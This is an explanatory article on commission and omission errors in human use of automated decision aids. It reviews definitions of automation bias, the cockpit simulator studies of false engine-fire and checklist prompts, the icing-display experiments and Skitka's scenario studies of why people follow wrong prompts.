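# Commission errors: acting too soon on the prompt of an automated decision aid

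## What is a commission error, and how does it differ from an omission error?

In automation research, a commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong message from an automated decision aid without checking it, or despite available evidence against it. An omission error occurs when a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka brought the two terms into use in the 1990s, in experiments with pilots and with students doing simulated flight tasks. Other researchers have since applied the terms to process control, medicine and, more recently, language models.

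A driver using a car's navigation aid can make both kinds of error. If the aid says to turn left into a one-way street, against the traffic, and the driver does so despite a no-entry sign at the corner, the driver has made a commission error by following a wrong instruction. If the aid gives no instruction as a motorway exit approaches, and the driver misses the exit while waiting for one, that is an omission error, even though overhead signs show the exit in large letters. In both cases the aid failed, but the road signs showed the correct information.

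### Alerts and recommendations

An automated decision aid is a device or program that alerts a person to a situation, diagnoses it or recommends an action, while the person decides. An autopilot that banks an aircraft by itself is not acting as a decision aid at that moment, and a pilot who fails to stop it has made a different kind of mistake. The aid's message to its user is a prompt, whether it is an alert, a diagnosis, a recommendation or a command. (The text that a user types into a language model goes by the same name and is something else.)

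Some automated aids only alert users that something needs attention and leave the response open, as a smoke detector does. Others, such as navigation aids, mostly recommend what to do. Many aids do both. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, describes an aid of this combined kind that was tested with students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. A panel in the corner of the screen notified them of events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and directed them to a response.

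An alert is false when there is no problem, but a recommendation can also be wrong when there is one, because the aid has misdiagnosed it or chosen the wrong remedy. The person who follows that recommendation takes a needless step and leaves the actual problem unaddressed.

The function an aid performs depends on its users as well as its designers. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) drew on their study of computer-aided detection in breast screening, where software marks areas of an X-ray that may show cancer. The designers meant the marks only as alerts. The clinician had to judge each area and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, and the procedure forbade clinicians from reversing a decision to recall after seeing the marks. A clinician who does so anyway has treated the absence of a mark as a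 diagnosis of "no cancer", and has therefore used an alerting tool as a source of advice.

### How Mosier and Skitka defined the errors

The definition's wording changed between publications, and the changes affect what counts as a commission error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes an early version from Mosier and colleagues, in which people commit the error when they "inappropriately follow" an aid's "directive or announcement". Skitka's NASA report uses "directive or warning" instead, omits "inappropriately", and describes two forms of the error. In one, a person follows the prompt "at the expense of verifying it" against other available information. In the other, a person follows it despite contradicting indications from other sources, which they may have seen.

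A missed problem counts as an omission error only if the person missed it because the aid failed to detect it. A driver who would have missed the exit even with no device in the car has made an ordinary mistake. Skitka therefore gave a second group of students the same events with no aid and compared how many each group missed.

The scoring was simpler than the definitions. Of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six that called for a response and gave a wrong directive at six others. Students were scored as making an omission error only if they did nothing, since even a wrong button press showed they were aware of the event. They were scored as making a commission error if they followed the wrong directive. A commission error is defined by how a person came to act, but the score reflected only the act, so a student who never looked at the gauge and one who studied it and misread it got the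 same mark.

### The two-by-two table

Two facts about the aid are enough to place both errors: whether it signals, and whether its signal or silence is right.

| | The aid is right | The aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The aid signals** | There is a real problem, or the advice is good. Following the prompt is correct; ignoring it is a mistake. | There is no problem, or the advice is bad. Following the prompt is a **commission error**. |
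| **The aid is silent** | Nothing needs doing. Carrying on is correct. | There is a problem that the aid missed. Carrying on because no prompt came is an **omission error**. |

Both errors are in the right-hand column, but the aid can fail without the user making either one. A driver who receives a wrong prompt but sees the no-entry sign and goes straight on has made no error. Designers have some control over which of the two right-hand cells has more cases, since a more sensitive aid generally misses less and raises more false alarms.

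The left-hand column also includes the mistake of ignoring a correct prompt, which has no settled name. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the neglect of automation "disuse" and blamed it largely on false alarms. Writers on clinical software sometimes call ignoring a correct prompt an error of dismissal. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, counted it as an omission error. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe for imaginary patients in a simulated system, and they scored an omission error whenever a student failed to detect a dangerous prescription, whether or not the system had raised an alert. In 8.3% of the scenarios with correct alerts, students overrode the warning and prescribed the drug. On Mosier and Skitka's definition these are not omission errors, because the aid did announce the problem. They also have the opposite psychological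 cause, since the student trusted the aid too little rather than too much. Anyone comparing omission rates across studies needs to know whether the totals include such cases.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Mosier and Skitka used the term "automation bias" for the tendency they thought caused both errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), writing on pilots in computerised cockpits, described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement", a rule of thumb that takes the place of actively searching for information and thinking carefully about it. On this account, people rely on the same habit when the aid is right, but nobody has reason to notice it because the response is quick and correct.

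More recent writing on artificial intelligence tends to define automation bias more narrowly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines it as a tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. This covers commission errors but leaves out omission errors, since a radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the software failed to mark has not accepted a recommendation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, start from the broader idea of over-reliance, but they too stress the case in which people favour a system's output over contradictory information. *Black Box Warning* (2023), on language models in infectious disease medicine, keeps the original distinction and anticipates both kinds of error. Its example of a commission error is a clinician who starts antiretroviral treatment too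 early in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal infection.

Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because one expects it to work. It describes how a person behaves before anything has gone wrong, and omission errors are its most obvious result. Some researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias by how the aid fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let participants in a simulated control room get used to a perfect aid, then made it fail by giving one group wrong advice and another group none. They attributed the effects of wrong advice to automation bias and the effects of missing advice to complacency. Mosier and Skitka would have classed both as automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both ideas,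 found that the field had usually treated them as independent, and proposed one model to explain both.

Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" because it implies a judgement of the operator. Someone with several tasks may rely on an aid they know is imperfect so that they can attend to the others. An aid can also contribute to a miss without the clinician deferring to it. A clinician who spends time working out why the software marked a dozen harmless spots may never finish searching the image, and may overlook a cancer as a result.

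"Misuse" is the broadest of these terms. Parasuraman and Riley use it to mean over-reliance on automation, including both monitoring failures and biased decisions, so it covers both commission and omission errors. They use "abuse" only for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

Research on alarms uses different terms. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the aid signals, from reliance, which is refraining from action when it is silent. Neither term implies fault, since people should comply with a true alarm. According to Alberdi and colleagues, undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. The two sets of terms fit together well, but "reliance" can cause confusion because Parasuraman and Riley's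 "over-reliance" covers both errors, while Meyer's "reliance" applies only when the aid is silent.

### Cases that strain the definitions

By Skitka's definition, following a wrong prompt is not a commission error if the person had no contrary evidence to check it against. For example, if a driver follows an aid's instruction the wrong way into a one-way street from which someone has stolen the sign, only the aid has failed. Experimenters avoid this problem by making the evidence easy to check. The students in Skitka's experiment had the gauges and the map on the same screen as the aid, and knew that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students in the prescribing experiment could open a drug reference from the alert itself, and were told to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

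Outside the laboratory, evidence can be more or less available. It may be in another room, or take ten minutes to find when the crew has only one. Sometimes the rules discourage looking for it. Alberdi and colleagues point out that pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, which warns of aircraft on a converging path, as genuine and to respond at once. A pilot who climbs in response to a false message has followed a wrong directive without verifying it, but has also done the job properly. The older definition excludes this case because it includes the word "inappropriately". Skitka's definition, read literally, counts it as a commission error, so the older definition is better on this point, even though it is vaguer.

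Skitka's second type of commission error, following a prompt in spite of contradicting indications, seems to cover users who checked the evidence and were still misled. In earlier process control experiments, which Lyell and colleagues cite, some people called up all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as looking without seeing. This still fits the idea of automation bias, since they looked at the evidence without taking it in. It is harder to classify someone who weighs the evidence carefully and agrees with the aid through an honest misjudgement. A score based on the action alone includes this person, though a definition based on using the aid's output as a substitute for thought should not.

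Some of these people would have made the same mistake without the aid. To allow for them, researchers can measure the baseline rate, which is how often people make that mistake on the same task unaided. Skitka held that commission errors are logically possible only where there is an aid, and so reported no unaided rate for them. Lyell and colleagues counted the equivalent mistake, leaving out a medicine that was safe and needed, in scenarios with no alerts. It happened in 7.4% of those scenarios, compared with 64.3% of the scenarios with a false alert. Skitka is right that a commission error, by definition, requires a prompt, but subtracting the baseline is still useful because it puts the effect of the false alerts at about 57 percentage points rather than 64.

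Published definitions disagree most about the case in which the aid wrongly shows "all normal" and the user stands down. Alberdi and colleagues, following Meyer, put any indication that "things are OK" under reliance, which makes the mistake an omission error. Laboratory studies of reliance sometimes use an explicit green "no target" label instead of silence. Skitka's wording also suggests an omission error, if only because "all normal" is neither a directive nor a warning. But "all normal" is plainly an announcement, and under the older wording, inappropriately following an announcement is a commission error. Wickens and colleagues' distinction between wrong advice and missing advice would also separate a false "all normal" from silence.

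A nurse who is worried about a patient may be about to call a doctor when the monitor's analysis comes up as "normal". If the message is wrong and the nurse doesn't call, a real problem gets no response, as in an omission error. But the cause may be quite different. The message ended an assessment that was under way, much as a false instruction would, whereas a green lamp that has glowed all night does not. It seems best to classify these errors by whether the aid issued a message about the case in hand. If it did, the message is a prompt, and standing down because of it is a commission error. A steady background indicator works like silence and belongs in the bottom row of the table. This rule departs somewhat from the compliance and reliance vocabulary, and a study that sorts mistakes by outcome will count the nurse's as an omission error.

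**A wrong prompt can lead the user to withhold something.** The false alerts in the prescribing experiment warned students against safe medicines. Students who obeyed removed the medicine from the order, so the patient went without it. Lyell and colleagues classed this as a commission error, although in everyday terms the student omitted something. The classification is sound because the student accepted a false claim that something was wrong and did what the prompt called for. In this field, the type of error depends on whether the aid gave a prompt, not on whether the user physically did something.

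### Omission bias is a different idea

In moral psychology, "commission" and "omission" refer to whether a person acts or doesn't act. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by action more severely than equal or greater harm caused by inaction. In experiments by Ritov and Baron (1990) on hypothetical vaccinations, participants were reluctant to accept a vaccine that might kill, even when the disease was more dangerous. Connolly and Reb (2003) failed to reproduce the effect, so how widely it applies is disputed.

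An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem that the aid did not announce. Omission bias is a preference for inaction, which a person can show without any machine and with all the facts in view. The driver who missed the exit made an omission error but had no such preference. If anything, omission bias should protect people against some commission errors, since a pilot who dreads causing harm by acting will be slow to shut down an engine because of one message. In the prescribing case, the bias would instead make the false alert easier to obey, because obeying it meant holding back.

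## What did pilots do when a cockpit aid gave a false prompt?

The research on commission errors began with a test of checklists at NASA's Ames Research Center. In the winter of 1990, Asaf Degani and Everett Palmer had airline crews fly a simulator with a new kind of electronic checklist, and on the last flight both engines lost power. Mosier, who worked at Ames, used the same runs to study how the crews decided what to do. She came to suspect that the more automatic checklists were discouraging crews from looking at the engines themselves.

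Mosier then began working with Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Skitka's report to NASA describes four years of joint work on automation bias, in which the Illinois group ran experiments with students while Mosier tested professional pilots. They were working together by October 1994, the date of a one-page conference paper they co-wrote with Heers, Marchioro and colleagues (1994), *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) argued that automated aids often short-circuit how even very experienced people make decisions. They cited evidence of both errors from pilots' own reports, flight simulators and student experiments unrelated to flying.

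### The wrong engine

A cockpit checklist sets out the steps for a routine job, such as starting the engines, or for an emergency. One pilot reads the items aloud and the crew carries them out. A paper checklist can't stop a hurried pilot from skipping a line, and *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) lists skipped items among the checklist errors found in airline accidents. An electronic checklist can keep track of what the crew has and hasn't done.

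Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared two electronic checklists with a paper one. With the "manual-sensed" checklist, the pilot touched each item on the screen, and the system then checked whether the crew had done it. With the "automatic-sensed" checklist, the system scanned the whole list as soon as the pilot called it up and turned the completed items green, so the pilot had to deal only with the rest. Segal (1994), who used the recordings to study crew communication in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, estimates that the system could sense about 70% of the items. Twelve two-pilot crews from one large American airline took part, four for each type of checklist. They had a full day of simulator training before the test flights.

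The emergency came on the fourth flight, just after take-off from San Francisco. An engine fire warning lit up and sounded for nine seconds, then stopped. At about the same moment, another crew reported over the radio that their aircraft had hit birds. There was no other sign of fire, such as a high engine temperature, but both engines on the pilots' own aircraft had lost power. The right engine was in much worse condition, with very little thrust, very low readings and a low vibration that the crew could hear, so the correct choice was to keep the left engine running.

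In later accounts, the checklist pointed crews to the left engine, but the engine instruments in front of them showed evidence against shutting it down. Parasuraman and Manzey report in their 2010 review that 75% of crews with the electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews with the paper one. The 75% covers only the automatic-sensed checklist, as Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) shows. Segal counts five wrong shutdowns among all eight electronic crews, which leaves two for the manual-sensed group.

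| Checklist | What the pilot did with it | Crews that shut down the left engine |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Read out every item | 1 of 4 |
| Manual-sensed | Touched every item, which the system then tested | 2 of 4 |
| Automatic-sensed | Dealt only with items the system had not marked as done | 3 of 4 |

More crews made the mistake when the system did more of the checking, but the groups were so small that one crew deciding differently would change any of the figures by 25 percentage points. If the type of checklist made no difference, and four of the eight paper and automatic-sensed crews were going to make the mistake anyway, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the automatic-sensed group about one time in four. The 75% and 25% are therefore unreliable estimates of how often pilots make this mistake.

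All twelve crews landed safely, and Segal doubts that the shutdown was a fair test of how well they did. With trouble so soon after take-off, a quick return to the runway is arguably the best response, and five of the six crews that returned fastest had electronic checklists. An experienced pilot who observed from the cockpit also rated the automatic-sensed crews highest for communication and decision making, at 4.3 out of 5, compared with about 3.9 for the paper crews. These are good reasons not to call the electronic crews worse overall, but they matter less for commission errors, since a crew can work together smoothly and land quickly after shutting down the better engine.

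The crews that left both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft, but the crews that shut one down did a larger share of their talking during the emergency. Segal suggests that pilots in the automated cockpits may have been discussing how to work the automation instead of the engine problem, though only an analysis of what they said could settle that.

*Electronic Checklists*, the report by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) on their simulation, also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who worked from memory. They concluded that both memorised steps and automatic checklists can discourage people from gathering information. A pilot working from memory runs through a drill, and a pilot using an automatic checklist relies on the system state it shows instead of reading the system's own instruments. So they saw the danger in making a procedure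 more automatic, which can happen without a computer.

### A poor route

Two years later, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested a different kind of prompt in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They asked 30 airline pilots to reroute a flight because of bad weather, using three versions of a planning program. In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a new route on a map and the computer calculated consequences such as fuel use. In the second, the pilot could also set limits, for example on turbulence, and have the computer find a route within them. The most advanced version proposed a route without being asked.

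In some cases the program proposed a poor route because it did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. The pilots could see the weather information and use the same software to work out alternatives. Even so, those who were given a proposed route were more likely to choose the poor one than those who had to sketch their own, and they explored other options less thoroughly.

This experiment fills two gaps in the checklist study. It involved no alarm or emergency, so panic or a drilled response can't explain the result. Every pilot also had a computer to help, so the comparison isolates the effect of being given a recommendation. But a route is seldom simply right or wrong, so some pilots who accepted the poor one may have weighed the forecast and misjudged it.

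### The false engine fire

In the best-known experiment in this literature, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the engine indication and crew alerting system, the display that reports faults to the crew, falsely announced an engine fire.

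Aviation Today reports that while the pilots prepared for the flights, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the aid gave its false prompt, none of the five showed a fire, but every pilot shut down the engine.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that a message of this kind was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had broken this rule during the experiment, which lasted about an hour, so ignorance of the correct procedure is a poor explanation for what they did.

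The set-up made the mistake easier because recognizing the false message meant noticing that five things had not happened. Skitka's students, who followed about 65% of the wrong directives they received, at least had a gauge or a map that clearly contradicted the aid.

When describing in the questionnaire how they had reached their decision, 67% of the pilots remembered at least one further sign of fire that had not been there. Mosier and her colleagues had not been looking for this effect, which they called "phantom memory". Mosier (2009) writes in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that the pilots used these recollections to justify shutting down the engine, and that the same thing happened in a later experiment, published in 2001, comparing pilots flying alone with crews of two.

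There are at least two possible explanations for this. The pilots may have misperceived the instruments, glancing at them and seeing the fire they expected. In that case their behaviour did fit the rule they gave in the questionnaire, because they thought they had confirmation. Or they may have acted on the message alone and filled in the rest later, since a person who has shut down an engine will tend to remember having had a good reason. Mosier favours something like the first explanation. She calls it a false coherence, a tendency to see what one expects instead of what is there, and she thinks experience can make it worse, because an experienced pilot knows exactly what a real engine fire looks like on the displays. We can't tell from the questionnaire which explanation is right, because the pilots filled it in after the event. We would need a record of where they looked during the flight.

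On either reading, pilots' accounts are poor evidence of what they checked. This is a problem for accident investigators, who often have to rely on such accounts, and for any study that measures verification by asking people what they checked.

The flights also included faults that the automation did not announce, such as a new altitude that failed to load properly, and pilots missed about 55% of them. Telling some pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Since every pilot shut down the engine after the false fire message, the difference in errors must come from the omission errors.

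### Was a fire warning a fair test?

All of the roughly two dozen pilots followed the false prompt, so the true rate among similar pilots in the same situation is unlikely to be far below 90%. The experiment's main weakness is that it tested only one situation. Each pilot met a single false prompt, always about a fire, so the results don't show how pilots would treat a false message about a fuel pump or a cabin door. Because no pilot resisted the prompt, the experiment also can't show what it would take for a pilot to resist.

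A false fire message is also an unusual kind of false prompt, because pilots train to respond to fire quickly. A 2017 article on emergency drills in the aviation magazine BCA describes a Boeing 737 procedure for engine fire or severe damage whose first steps the crew had to carry out from memory. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, faults a crew who had fire lights shortly after take-off and interrupted the emergency checklist after two steps to brief the flight attendants. Pilots trained this way will feel that a fire message calls for action first. Some of the responses measured in the 1998 experiment may therefore reflect good training applied to a false message.

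Training can also teach a pilot to read too much into one signal. The FAA describes another crew who saw an ignition light come on and wrongly assumed that an engine had failed. In their training, that light had come on only with an engine failure, and the FAA suggests this may have conditioned them to see it only as a sign of one. Simulator sessions could have the same effect with fire messages if those messages are never false.

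Urgency alone seems to make pilots check less. Mosier describes a study that she and other colleagues published in 2007, in which pilots had to diagnose a problem from cockpit information that sometimes conflicted. When indicators disagreed, the pilots generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, however, they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant information and got more diagnoses wrong, and time pressure did more harm when the information conflicted. A fire message creates time pressure even if the experimenter sets no time limit. The 2007 result therefore makes it more likely that pilots would have checked a less urgent false message more carefully.

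The 1998 experiment had no unaided comparison for the shutdown either. This matters less than it seems to, because a pilot who gets no fire message and sees five normal indicators has no reason to shut down an engine, so the baseline rate must be close to zero. A more useful comparison would be with a false report from another source, such as a flight attendant who calls to say that there are flames on the wing. If pilots shut down the engine just as readily then, their mistake would have much more to do with fire than with automation. If they checked the instruments first, that would be strong evidence that they place special trust in the machine.

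### Ice on the wing or on the tail

The experiment in Sarter and Schroeder (2001), *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, comes closest to supplying what the fire study lacked. It included a group with no aid, and each pilot met the hazard many times. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches to landing during which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display, so each group flew 180 approaches.

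Ice is a good subject for such a test because the right response depends on where it forms. Ice on the wings can make them stall, or stop producing enough lift, and the pilot should then lower the nose and add power. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can make the tail stall and the nose drop. The pilot should then do nearly the opposite, pulling back on the controls and, if the flaps were recently extended, returning them to their earlier setting. A pilot who mistakes one kind of stall for the other can make the problem worse.

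The status display showed where the ice was and left the pilot to decide how to respond, while the command display showed what to do with the controls. Either could be wrong. The evidence against a wrong prompt was the aircraft's behavior, including buffet, the shaking that warns of a stall. The researchers used buffets and stalls to judge how well the pilots coped.

Both groups with an aid handled the ice better than the unaided pilots when the information was correct, and worse when it was incorrect. The second result matters more for commission errors because the unaided pilots' performance provides a baseline, and the incorrect prompts must have caused the drop below it.

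Wrong information harmed performance most when it came from the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who reads an instruction to pull back can do so immediately, whereas one who reads "tailplane icing" on a status display still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the meantime that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with tailplane icing. A pilot who has rarely met a type of icing also has little experience to check the display against. Sarter and Schroeder advised designers of high-risk systems to prefer status displays unless they can be sure the aid is perfectly reliable, and extended the advice to space flight, medicine and process control.

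The contrary evidence was weaker here than in the fire study. A pilot could check for a fire by looking at the instruments, but could tell where the ice was only from the aircraft's handling, which was hard to interpret and might change late. Some pilots who followed the wrong prompts may have had nothing clear to check them against, and by Skitka's definition they would not have made a commission error. The experiment is better evidence that wrong prompts do harm than that pilots ignored contrary evidence.

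The advice about command displays also looks less secure now. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) returned to the icing problem with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. The aid could again be wrong, but this time commands did no more harm than status information. The 2001 finding came from comparing nine pilots with nine others, so the difference could easily have been due to who happened to be in each group. Instructors, who regularly see other pilots make mistakes, may also be quicker to doubt a command. Until someone repeats the comparison with larger groups, the case for status displays is reasonable but unproven.

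McGuirl and Sarter mainly wanted to know whether pilots would use the aid better if they knew its level of confidence. They told one group of 15 pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other 15 saw a display of its confidence that changed from moment to moment. The pilots with the changing display had fewer stalls and judged the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. The false-fire study measured the shutdown itself, but a pilot who follows a wrong prompt during an approach through ice has some time to notice and undo the mistake.

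## Why would a prompt end a person's assessment early?

The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message seem to have known that such a message was not enough to act on. Psychologists have proposed five main causes for this lapse: the wish to save mental effort, the salience of the prompt, the authority people grant to machines, a sense of shared responsibility, and the wish for a quick answer. Several can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can partly tell them apart.

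### The proposed causes

Checking a prompt takes work, and people tend to do as little mental work as they can get away with. Psychologists call this the "cognitive miser" hypothesis. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace Mosier and Skitka's account of automation bias to this hypothesis. On this view, people may stop looking even if they don't hold machines in any special regard, because the aid lets them get an answer with almost no effort and is usually right. If saving effort is the cause, commission errors should be more common when the other evidence is hard to reach or the person is busy, and less common when the person can check it at a glance.

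Skitka's gauge-monitoring experiment gives only mixed support to the idea that people follow an aid to save effort. Her students could check the aid with a glance and still followed most of its wrong directives, though the joystick task competed for their attention. Students with the aid also showed no sign of having saved effort. They rated the task as just as hard as students without the aid did, reported trying just as hard, and tracked the moving target no better.

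The **salience** of a prompt is how strongly it draws attention. A prompt usually appears suddenly, often with a sound or a flash, and describes the problem in words. The evidence against it may be a gauge needle in its usual position. Skitka worried that some aids are psychologically "loud" enough to keep people from noticing anything else. If salience is the cause, making a gauge flash whenever its reading contradicted the aid would prevent errors, even if the gauge took as long to read as before.

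People may also grant the machine **authority** because they believe it knows better than they do. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Telling participants why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. If authority is the cause, errors should depend on what people believe about the aid, and people should give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from a machine.

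In Skitka's experiment, the more strongly students believed that the aid made their responses more accurate, the more commission errors they made (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match). Students who thought the aid often gave wrong directives made fewer. (Skitka interprets this second correlation the opposite way in the text, but the labels in her table support the interpretation given here.) On average, though, students underestimated the aid, thinking its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it, even though they knew that the gauges were always accurate.

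Another possible cause is **shared responsibility**. Someone working with an aid may feel like one member of a team, and people often try less hard in a team, an effect called social loafing. Skitka cites Harkins and Szymanski (1989), who asked people to watch a screen for brief flashes and found more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when people worked alone. If people treat the aid as a teammate, making them feel answerable for the result should reduce errors. Of the attitudes Skitka measured, the feeling that the aid had allowed students to off-load responsibility correlated most strongly with commission errors, at 0.66. But the students answered these questions after the task, and someone who has just followed an aid for an hour may therefore conclude that the aid was in charge.

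*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which focuses on military systems, raises a moral version of the same concern. An aid that can help harm people may act as a "moral buffer" and weaken its user's sense of responsibility, especially if the user sees the interface as a legitimate authority. Institutions can have a similar effect even when the user isn't biased. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software was particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A judge who follows a doubtful score for that reason does so despite knowing the contrary evidence.

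Finally, some people find an open question uncomfortable. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski described the **need for closure** as a desire for any answer over confusion or ambiguity. A prompt provides a ready-made answer. On this account, people who score high on a need-for-closure questionnaire would stop checking sooner than others, and so would anyone under time pressure, because a deadline gives them a reason to settle the question quickly.

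### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

These causes can produce a commission error in two ways. In short-circuited analysis, people act on the prompt before looking at the other evidence. In discounting, they see the contrary evidence but give it too little weight. Effort, salience, shared responsibility and the need for closure mostly lead people to stop looking. Authority can lead to either, since someone who trusts the machine may see no point in checking a gauge, or may check it and assume it is broken.

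The two accounts call for different remedies. Suppose a pilot shuts down an engine after a fire message while the temperature gauge reads normal. If the pilot never looked at the gauge, the designer can put the reading next to the message, or the airline can require the crew to read it aloud before they touch the fuel switch. If the pilot looked and decided the gauge must be wrong, neither change will help, and the pilot needs a better idea of how often each instrument is right. Skitka thought discounting would make remedies "very, very difficult if not impossible" to construct, so she had a practical reason to hope that people were failing to look.

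Jovchevski and colleagues draw almost the same distinction in moral terms. They call automation bias "weak" when a person follows an aid without consulting the evidence, and "strong" when a person follows it despite having attended to contrary evidence. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, which means treating the aid's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from the aid. They apply both terms only where a competent person in that job could have recognised the contrary evidence with reasonable effort, so an operator with an impossible workload does not count as biased.

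### The three scenario studies

To decide between short-circuited analysis and discounting, Skitka gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. She told them what both showed and how often each was right, so they didn't need to check the gauges themselves. She reasoned that people who discount gauges should still favour the computer, but that if the students showed no preference, the errors in her earlier experiments must have come from a failure to check.

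In the first study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. In the scenario, which Skitka based on the wrong-engine emergency in the checklist experiment, they hear a bang, smell smoke and find the aircraft hard to handle. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. After a comprehension test, the students chose which engine to shut down 18 times. The choices varied in how often the computer was right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time), how often the gauges were right (the same three levels), and whether the nearest airport was close or far. (Some passages of Skitka's report give the highest accuracy as 99%.) Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

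The average was 0.01, almost exactly in the middle. Because the scores were close together, a standard calculation puts the true average between about −0.07 and 0.09. Students as a group therefore chose the computer at most about 55% of the time, which rules out a large preference for it. When one source was more reliable, students chose it the great majority of the time, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

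However, the students were split in a way the average doesn't show. Few scored near zero, and the most common scores were −0.33 and +0.33. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices, the computer was more reliable in another six, and the gauges were more reliable in the remaining six. Students who always followed the more reliable source would score 0.33 if they sided with the computer in every tie and −0.33 if they sided with the gauges. Other patterns could give the same scores, but many students do seem to have had a favourite source and used it only to break ties.

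The next two studies addressed a flaw in the earlier experiments. The aid's wrong directives had always called for action, while the gauges usually indicated no action or a different one. Students might therefore have followed the aid because they preferred doing something to doing nothing, a tendency known as action bias. Both sources had called for action in the airplane study, but only one did in the car and reactor studies, and Skitka varied which one.

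| Scenario | Students | What the sources called for | Average choice (−1 = always gauges, +1 = always computer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 70 | Shutting down different engines | 0.01 |
| Car | 69 | Stopping, or driving on | −0.01 |
| Reactor | 61 | Shutting down, or carrying on | 0.04 |

In the car study, students imagined driving home late in a new luxury car. For half of them, a computerised voice warned that the engine was overheating and told them to stop, but the gauges were normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the fault and the computer found nothing wrong, even when the driver asked it to check again. The students again made 18 choices. This time the risk came from stopping, and it depended on whether they were in a safe, familiar neighbourhood or a dangerous part of town.

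Students again showed no preference for the computer on average, but they tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should stop. They did so in eight of the nine combinations of reliability. In the ninth, where the computer was right half the time and the gauges 90% of the time, students favoured the gauges whether or not these indicated stopping. The tendency appeared only in the safe neighbourhood. In the dangerous one, students showed no general preference for stopping or driving on.

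In the reactor study, students imagined supervising a shift at a nuclear power plant. Either the computer or the gauges indicated that the core was overheating, and the question was whether to order an emergency shutdown, which could leave thousands of homes without electricity for hours. Here the risk lay in waiting, because in half the choices an overheating core could release harmful radioactivity. Each source was right 90% or 80% of the time. (Skitka again gives the number of choices as 18, though this design has only eight combinations.)

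Students shut the reactor down in a little over two-thirds of their choices, whether the warning came from the computer (average choice 0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). This tendency was much stronger when waiting could release radioactivity, but it persisted when waiting could not.

All the students also completed a general personality inventory and a need-for-closure questionnaire. In each study, one trait correlated with a preference for the computer: closed-mindedness in the airplane study, intolerance of ambiguity in the car study and a preference for order in the reactor study. All three belong to the need-for-closure scale, which mildly supports that theory. But the correlations were weak, at 0.26 or 0.27, the trait differed each time, and a study that tests about ten traits has roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one such correlation by luck. The need for closure also had little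 opportunity to affect the students' choices, because it should make people stop looking for evidence, and the students had all the evidence from the start.

### Is action bias a bias?

An unnecessary stop in a safe street takes a few minutes, whereas driving on may ruin the engine. It is sensible to lean towards the less harmful mistake, and how far the students leaned mostly depended, as it should, on how harmful each mistake would be. Skitka's results therefore don't quite support her conclusion that people's decisions in such settings are "far less rationally based" than many suppose.

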